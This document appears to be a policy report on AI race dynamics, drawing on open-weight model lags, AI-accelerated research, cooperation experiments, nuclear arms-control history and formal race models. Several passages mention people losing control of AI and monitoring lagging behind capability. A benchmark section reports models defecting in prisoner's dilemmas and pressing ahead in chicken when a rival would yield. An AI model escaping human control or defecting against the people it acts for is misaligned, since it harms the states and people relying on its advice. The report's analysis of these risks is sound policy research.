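*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how long open-weight models take to match a capability after it first reaches the market. For each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

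A government may therefore have only three to six months after a new capability's public release to keep it from spreading. It has longer if the developer first keeps the model private, which Raschka notes can happen. The index measures general ability, so a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower.

The lag has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened controls on rented chips and American companies have made it harder to train new models on their models' answers. Governments can still restrict the release of later models and the large data centres needed to run millions of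 copies, but they can't make a published model private again.

Better methods cause a slower kind of loss. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, meaning fewer specialised chips or less time on them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Suppose states cap training at a level *M* times below what a dangerous system needs today. If the requirement halves every *h* months, the cap stops working after

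*t* = *h* × log₂ *M* months.

With a tenfold margin and a halving time of eight months, the cap lasts about 27 months. If researchers with AI assistants shorten the halving time to four months, it lasts about 13 months. States could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would affect more companies and more ordinary uses.

A limit on only one part of training has a related weakness. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that companies held back in the first stage of training could use the time to find better training methods, and that their models might then improve suddenly when the limit ended.

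### How fast the room for restraint is shrinking

If AI speeds up AI research, governments will have less time to respond to each advance. The most direct recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026. It reports the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after the first stage of training. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 40 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

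These small differences have accompanied large changes in what OpenAI's models can do.

| Model | Loss | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He doubts that work on monitoring and controlling AI would keep up.

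METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

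This does not mean that AI has made progress seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then used two years of research at once. If so, the acceleration is partly a delayed gain that the company can't repeat every year.

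The measurement has problems too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in how OpenAI measured the loss, though thezvi doubts it. Thezvi also points out that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models still improved greatly in that time because companies got better at reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

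Kaplan also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out this later stage. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader measures of capability don't show the recent break in trend.

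METR also studied Anthropic for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. But staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Either they overestimate their gains or something else, such as computing time, still limits much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the study.

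In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger offers another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same technique later, because each company sped up once, and runaway progress should produce repeated accelerations.

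AI systems also still need human researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents could complete 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such records of real work show much slower progress than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. That weakens the case for an imminent runaway, but a doubling in seven months is still fast compared with diplomacy. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years. If Anthropic kept up its recent pace for that long, it would make as much progress as it would have made in nearly five years at its earlier rate.

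AI researchers are also becoming more dependent on coding agents. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. The researchers could still work without the agents, as they did a few years ago, but a company that gave them up would fall behind if its competitors kept them.

### The case against a single point of no return

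An arms race closes off different choices at different times. A published model cannot be recalled once it is released, whereas a cap on compute becomes less effective over months or years. Missing one deadline need not mean missing the rest. The superpowers, for example, limited nuclear arms many times after the Baruch Plan failed. An agreement on AI might come too late to keep one generation of models secret but early enough to limit the next.

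Nobody can reliably say in advance where the important thresholds lie. OpenAI had its loss figures for years but could not tell from them when its models would become good at mathematics. It therefore proposes a series of common limits, each of which companies would cross only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. A single announced deadline also gives rivals a reason to race towards it, because restraint is hard to sustain when both sides believe they are in the last round. If the deadline passes without disaster, as Einstein's did, people may stop listening to later, better-founded warnings.

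Two of the losses could still be final for everyone at once. If one state gained a lasting decisive advantage, or if people lost control of AI, there might be no independent rivals left to negotiate a later agreement. Nobody knows whether either will happen or how capable AI would have to be to cause it, so governments can't plan to stop just short of that point. They would have to set limits together while still disagreeing about how close that point was.

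## Do people and states learn to cooperate, and does the lesson last?

Psychologists and economists have used games played for small sums of money to study how people cooperate against a shared danger. The nuclear age was a much larger test, but it happened only once, so historians still disagree about whether governments learned to cooperate or did what suited them at the time.

### Tit for tat

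Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to write computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. Axelrod (2023) recalls in *A Passion for Cooperation* that he received 14 entries from five academic disciplines. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, was the simplest entry, and it won. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 programs. Tit for tat won again, even though all the entrants knew it had won the first.

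Tit for tat never outscored its opponent in a match, because it can't defect more often than the other player does. It won overall because most programs cooperated with it, which earned them more points, while aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. The successful programs were rarely the first to defect. They punished a defection promptly and went back to cooperating as soon as the other side did.

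Axelrod also proved that a small group of such players can succeed among players who always defect. Take the payoffs from the first table in this report, and suppose each player gives the next round 0.9 times the weight of the present one. Two constant defectors earn 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 each. Two tit for tat players earn 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 each. Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses the first round and earns 9. If a share *p* of its matches are against its own kind, and the defectors mostly meet each other, tit for tat does better when

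30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

so *p* only has to exceed 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

The tournaments left out misunderstandings, which Axelrod regards as the most important criticism of his work. If one tit for tat player mistakes a friendly move for a hostile one, the two players take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round each instead of 3. Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu later reran the second tournament with errors, and a more generous version of tit for tat that let 10 per cent of defections go unpunished did well. Under that rule, a single mistake still leads to nine retaliations on average. This has little effect on scores in a game of several hundred rounds, but two nuclear powers might not survive nine retaliations.

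Generous players can also be exploited. At a conference in 1988, Axelrod had an American specialist, Catherine Kelleher, and a Soviet specialist, Sergei Blagovolin, play nine rounds. He told them that each choice had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong. Kelleher cooperated three times and Blagovolin five. Blagovolin thought most of her defections were errors, but she had defected on purpose because she expected him to be as forgiving as Soviet foreign policy was at the time.

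Axelrod cites evidence from real crises in Paul Huth's study of 58 attempts to deter an imminent attack between 1885 and 1983. Defenders who matched the attacker's military moves were 33 per cent more likely to succeed than those who did less or more. This is a correlation, and stopping an attack is a narrower achievement than ending an arms race. The tournaments show that selfish players can learn to cooperate without anyone to enforce it, but they don't show that states will, partly because no program could eliminate another by winning a few early rounds.

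### Groups facing a shared danger

Other experiments made groups face a shared risk of losing money. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they ran a known risk of losing it all.

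A fair share was €20, so players in a successful group kept €20 on average. Players who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 if the risk of loss was 90 per cent, €20 if it was 50 per cent and €36 if it was 10 per cent. Five of the ten groups reached the target at the highest risk, one of ten did at the middle risk and none did at the lowest. People therefore responded to the size of the danger, but half the groups still failed when the risk was 90 per cent, most of them by a small amount.

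Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told IPS that the groups that failed might learn and do better if they played again. Learning from failure in this way doesn't help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Governments also act for other people, which can change how they behave. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three, which played three games in a row. When players could elect representatives, they tended to choose selfish ones, who gave less than their share. Fairer players then made up nearly all of the shortfall, so the groups could still succeed.

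In these games everyone knew the target. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that cooperation survived uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be, but collapsed when players didn't know how much they had to do to avoid it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a follow-up in which Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain players were about the target.

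Ten players bought chips that stood for cuts in emissions. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought too few. The required number was either exactly 150 or a random number from a range around 150. A group could buy at most 100 cheap chips, so it had to buy expensive ones as well.

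Uncertainty matters because it changes how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the required number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one in a hundred. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, a total of €0.20, but the chip costs €1. The whole group gains ten times as much, or €2, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would gain if everyone bought more. A narrower range makes each chip more likely to prevent the catastrophe.

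| Chips required | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15.05 | 80% |

Groups began to succeed only when a chip was worth more to its buyer than the €1 it cost.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through a version of Milinski's game could help groups reach the target. The game had 240 participants, with ten groups in each condition. Some groups knew they needed to give $120. The others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240, and some of these later received a warning that narrowed the range. The team then compared how many groups gave at least $120.

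| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Target of $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 after round 5 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 after round 5 | 70% |

The most precise warning clearly raised contributions. But with only ten groups in each condition, chance could explain the difference between 30 and 70 per cent. Only two of the ten groups that received this warning gave $132, or $22 per member, which would have made them completely safe. The other eight gave less, betting that the target would be lower.

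States have tools that these players lacked, such as inspections and sanctions, and much more than $40 at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to diplomacy. But any state that doubts whether its own restraint will make the difference has the same incentive to leave restraint to others. Nobody can say to within 10 per cent how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, so fear of reaching that point alone is unlikely to hold an agreement together.

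### AI models in the same games

Governments may soon take advice from AI models in such situations, or let the models act for them. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented dilemmas with the structure of standard games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played against a copy of itself.

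The models chose the action that was best for both sides 61 per cent of the time. The average was 77 per cent in chicken, 57 per cent in the stag hunt and 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, but individual models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Wording also mattered, as the models defected about 91 per cent of the time on average when Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the payoffs.

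They then changed the rules for six of the models. Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommended a move to each side, raised the rate of good choices by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, contracts increased the share of games that ended in a crash from 6 to 38 per cent. Models often pressed ahead when they learned that the other side would give way.

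Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study, and each dilemma was a single written decision without a history between the players, so the scores don't reliably predict how a government's own systems would behave. But the differences between models are a good reason to test any AI adviser before a crisis, since two governments could describe the same dispute to different models and get opposite advice.

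### What it means for a state to learn

The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) that the superpowers learned from living with nuclear weapons. He found different degrees of learning in five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the risk of losing control of them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the design of each side's forces. In simple learning, a government finds a better way to pursue the same goal. In complex learning, it changes its goals or priorities, for example by deciding that its own safety depends partly on its enemy feeling safe.

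A government can learn unevenly because it consists of many people. Nye quotes a Soviet general, Talenskii, who wrote in 1965 that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than thinking nuclear war could still serve political ends. A lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, objected that giving up on victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler attributed the spread of such ideas to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what would solve it. In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists developed the ideas that enemies could both gain from limiting their arms and that each was safer if both could survive an attack and retaliate. Some of them later advised President Kennedy. Soviet scientists encountered these ideas at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the Russell-Einstein manifesto.

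Adler's best example is missile defence. When the Americans proposed limiting it in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant because he thought defending one's own people was plainly moral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. But Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the United States would build the better defence, so they might have signed without accepting the theory. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) makes a similar point about START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but each defined it in a way that served its own plans.

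Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, warned against treating every policy change as learning, which he defined as a change in beliefs that comes from interpreting experience. A government can change policy without learning, because its power, interests or leaders have changed. It can also learn but keep its old policy because officials or voters block a new one, or it can learn the wrong lesson. Levy lists leaders who invoked Munich over Korea, Suez, Cuba, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. Those situations had little in common, so the leaders may have used Munich to defend decisions they already favoured.

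Rivals can draw incompatible lessons from the same event, as India and Pakistan did. After a terrorist attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001, the two countries massed troops along their border for months but didn't go to war. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014) reports that India concluded that a long mobilisation could force Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Either lesson gives a government reason to stand firm in the next crisis. Khan and Jacobs add that American intervention helped end almost all the crises of that decade, so neither country had much practice at ending one without help.

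To show that a state learned to cooperate, a historian would need evidence that its leaders' beliefs changed after an experience and that their new beliefs led to the new policy. The case would be stronger if the policy outlasted the leaders who adopted it.

### From the Cuban crisis to the test ban

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He blockaded the island while his advisers debated whether to bomb the sites. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day American sailors dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

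Kennedy and Khrushchev had struggled to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis. American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important letters. To save time, he broadcast his final acceptance of the deal on Moscow radio. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. They first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours and each superpower wanted to explain its naval movements to the other.

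The hotline is a clear case of learning. Officials had discussed the idea before 1962, but the crisis exposed the problem, which the hotline addressed directly. Later governments kept and modernised it. The agreement was also easy to make, because the hotline cost almost nothing and limited no weapons.

The test ban is harder to interpret. The superpowers had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year on its territory, but the United States wanted at least seven. In a June speech, Kennedy urged Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing. On 2 July Khrushchev offered to leave underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, out of the ban. Negotiators finished the treaty in Moscow that month.

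The speed suggests that the crisis had changed what both leaders wanted, although the United States and Britain had already offered almost the same treaty in August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis, and Moscow had refused it. Other things had also changed by the following summer. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev's foreign policy, compares theories of learning with three rival explanations: the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China and domestic politics. The quarrel with China is a strong candidate because talks between the Soviet and Chinese communist parties broke down in Moscow in the same month, and a test ban would put pressure on China, which had not yet tested a bomb.

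The superpowers also gave up little under the treaty. Both had just finished large series of tests in the atmosphere, and most of the nuclear tests they ever carried out came after 1963, underground. The treaty did end most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere.

Soviet leaders also drew a less cooperative lesson from the crisis. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964. His successors kept the hotline and the test ban, but they enlarged the Soviet force of long-range land-based missiles from a few dozen at the time of the crisis to about 1,500 a decade later. They agreed to limit that force only after the build-up.

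### The habit of not using nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the strategists in Adler's network, made this the subject of his 2005 Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*. He recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had said that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty unless the nuclear powers disarmed.

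Schelling thought that not using nuclear weapons had become a convention, which people follow largely because they expect others to. In the early 1950s the Eisenhower administration tried to treat nuclear weapons like any other weapons, and Secretary of State Dulles wanted to remove the taboo on them. But in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". Each war that ended without the use of nuclear weapons strengthened the expectation that they would not be used.

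Schelling argued that the convention works because the line is simple. Everyone can tell whether a state has crossed it, even though the line is arbitrary in terms of damage, since a small nuclear weapon may do less than a large conventional bombing raid. Enemies can settle on "no nuclear weapons" without talking, but "only small ones" would require them to agree on how small, where and against whom.

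Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* stresses fear of retaliation, which explains part of the record. But nuclear powers have also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States didn't use them in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although both lost. This goes further than the restraint over poison gas in the Second World War, which protected only countries that could retaliate with gas. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye quotes, thought American caution might owe more to moral concerns and public relations than to fear of escalation.

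Leaders may have held back for less flattering reasons. Guerrillas offer few targets worth a nuclear weapon, and America's opponents in Vietnam and the Soviet Union's in Afghanistan had powerful backers. The public may not share the taboo, and if restraint depends mainly on leaders, one leader could end it. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war in which a nuclear strike would kill two million Iranian civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers, and a majority approved of the strike.

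Still, the non-use of nuclear weapons is the strongest evidence that states can learn restraint, since it has lasted for 81 years under many kinds of government. *AI coöperation is more possible than you think* (423175, 2022) takes Schelling's lecture as a model and suggests that the size of an AI system could serve as a similar bright line. Size is easy to ask about, but developers keep getting more capability from systems of the same size, so the line would have to move, which makes it hard to build a convention around.

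### How the nuclear treaties ended

The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear forces have lasted less well than the two countries' habit of not using nuclear weapons. Both countries have also left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members photograph each other's territory.

| Treaty | In force | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 1972–2002 | Restricted defences against long-range missiles | The United States withdrew |
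| INF | 1988–2019 | Banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Open Skies | Since 2002 | Allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; others remain |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads | Expired |

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty because he wanted a missile defence against countries such as North Korea, and he argued that the treaty was made for a hostile relationship that no longer existed. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but could do little about it. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia has since deployed new missiles of this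 kind, and President Vladimir Putin has presented several unusual nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defence.

The INF Treaty ended for two reasons. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The inspections that might once have helped settle such a dispute had ended in 2001. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

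Quarrels over access weakened the Open Skies Treaty. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia complained of American restrictions. The United States lost little by leaving the treaty, because it had excellent satellites. Many of its smaller allies lacked such satellites and had valued the flights more.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would respect its limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump preferred a new agreement that would include China. Mint reports that New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the United States and Russia without binding limits on their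 long-range nuclear forces.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reports that the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had never met as a group before. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", the formula Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in Geneva in November 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date, format or goal for it.

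The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration had no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation positive but wanted action on disarmament.

Endorsing the formula is a poor predictor of what states do next. Reagan and Gorbachev adopted it and signed the INF Treaty two years later. The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and about seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on alert.

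A treaty between three powers would also be harder to design. China rejects talks on three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI's estimates for January 2026, as reported by Mint, are 620 warheads for China, 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States. Equal limits would either let China build thousands more or require the other two to give up most of theirs. Some American strategists want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time. If the United States and Russia each insisted on having as many warheads as the other two countries combined, no agreement could satisfy both unless China had none.

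### Forgetting or interest

On one reading, governments learned to cooperate out of fear and then forgot the lesson. Miller writes in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* that the crises and near misses of the early Cold War spurred governments to build an order that would reduce nuclear dangers. As people who remembered those crises left office, fewer officials felt the same urgency. Institutions also weakened. The United States created a separate arms control agency in 1961 but merged it into the State Department in 1999.

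But the officials who ended the treaties knew their history. Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary when the United States left the ABM Treaty, had held the same post in the 1970s. He and his colleagues thought the old lesson no longer applied. Lebow and Zhang (2024) note in *History, Learning, and International Relations* that historical lessons help determine what policymakers see as a threat. An official who remembers Soviet cheating on the germ weapons ban will see different dangers in a treaty from an official who remembers the Cuban missile crisis.

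States may instead have cooperated only when it served their interests, which fits the dates better. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles once it had roughly caught up. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty when Russia was too weak to compete, and lost interest in agreements with Russia alone as China's arsenal grew.

The interest reading does not easily explain why a state would restrain itself alone. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 while the United States continued testing. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, he continued the halt until 1987 and let American scientists install seismic equipment near Soviet test sites. He wanted to cut military spending, but pausing tests saved little money and gave the Americans a chance to move ahead. Gorbachev had few fixed views on security when he took office and listened to outside experts, which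 fits Adler's account of how new ideas reach governments.

The two readings also overlap, because a government's idea of its interests depends on its beliefs. In 1967 Kosygin thought that missile defence made his country safer. If he had come to believe that it only provoked the Americans to build more missiles, he would have seen Soviet interests differently, even though the weapons had not changed.

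States' interests explain what happened to the large nuclear treaties better than forgetting does, but learning helps to explain the hotline and the habit of not using nuclear weapons. Both require the same of every state, and they still make sense when one side grows stronger. Treaty limits on weapon numbers reflected a particular balance between two countries and lost support as it shifted. The balance in AI can shift within months, so a fixed cap might lose support much faster than the nuclear treaties did, unless the parties had agreed in advance how to revise it.

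## Is the AI race a cooperate-defect problem?

People who think a pause in AI development is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Since 2013 researchers have built formal models of the race, and in most of them the type of game depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the players would lose in one.

### How danger changes the game

Suppose two states can each race to build a very powerful AI system or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of getting the 100, which is worth 50 on average. But racing may end in a disaster, such as people losing control of the system, and then both states get −100. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if anyone races.

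A lone racer can expect 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*. The state that holds back can expect −100*p*, because it shares the disaster but not the prize. If both race, each can expect 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 50 − 150*p*.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −100*p*, 100 − 200*p* |
| A races | 100 − 200*p*, −100*p* | 50 − 150*p*, 50 − 150*p* |

If B holds back, A gains by racing when 100 − 200*p* is more than 50, which means *p* is below 0.25. If B races, A gains by racing when 50 − 150*p* is more than −100*p*, which means *p* is below 1. Both prefer mutual restraint to a joint race whenever *p* is above 0. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 0 and 0.25, and a stag hunt when it is between 0.25 and 1.

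When *p* is just above 0.25, the stag hunt still requires a lot of trust. A should hold back only if it thinks B will do the same with probability at least (1 − *p*)/(3*p*). That threshold is 78 per cent when *p* is 0.3 and 33 per cent when *p* is 0.5.

So far the risk has been the same whether one state races or both do. Suppose instead that it is 0.3 when one races and 0.6 when both do, because each state takes fewer precautions when it has a competitor. If B holds back, A gets 50 by holding back and 40 by racing. If B races, A gets −30 by holding back and −40 by racing. Holding back is now each state's best choice whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

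This requires the risk of disaster to be much higher when both states race than when only one does. If the risk is 30 per cent when one state races alone, it has to be above about 53 per cent when both race. Two independent projects that each had a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster would have a combined risk of 51 per cent, which is slightly too low. If racing alone is fairly safe but racing together isn't, with risks of, say, 20 and 50 per cent, the game becomes chicken, and each state wants to be the only one that races.

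At the other extreme, both states may prefer to race. If a joint race brought new medicines and other benefits sooner, and so was worth 60 instead of 50, then at any risk below about 6 per cent both would prefer it to mutual restraint, and there would be no cooperate-defect problem to solve.

### Why rivals cut corners

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a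 team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities range from 0 to *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more than haste. Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, which is worth ε*se*/*μ*. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

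*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

When two teams are bitter enemies and *μ* is 1, each takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had the same chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. The risk rises to 80 per cent with five teams and falls to zero if there are two teams with half the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that someone always builds the AI and that the level of enmity between rivals limits how much worse a disaster can be than a rival's victory, so a bitter enemy has nothing to lose by risking disaster. In later models, states can decide whether to race at all, and in some of them a disaster can be far worse than defeat.

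### When holding back becomes stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND Corporation, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to safety. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

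Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the value of that increase exceeds the cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the cost is greater, the game is a stag hunt. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and the slower country keeps a 30 per cent chance of winning. The left side is then 16, so any cost above 16 makes mutual caution stable. If losing is worth 60, a cost above 8 is enough.

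In this model, accelerating is always the best reply to an accelerating rival, but only because both countries face the full danger as soon as one of them accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if a joint race were more dangerous than one country accelerating alone, as the worked example shows.

They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, so caution depends partly on what the countries earn in the meantime. Suppose accelerating brings a gain of 16 and a loss of 10. If each country sticks to one pace and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable only if a cautious country earns at least 0.67 more per round than a lone accelerator would. At 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, much as it does when players expect the last round of a repeated game.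 This earnings condition is also hard to meet because the faster developer will often have the better products to sell.

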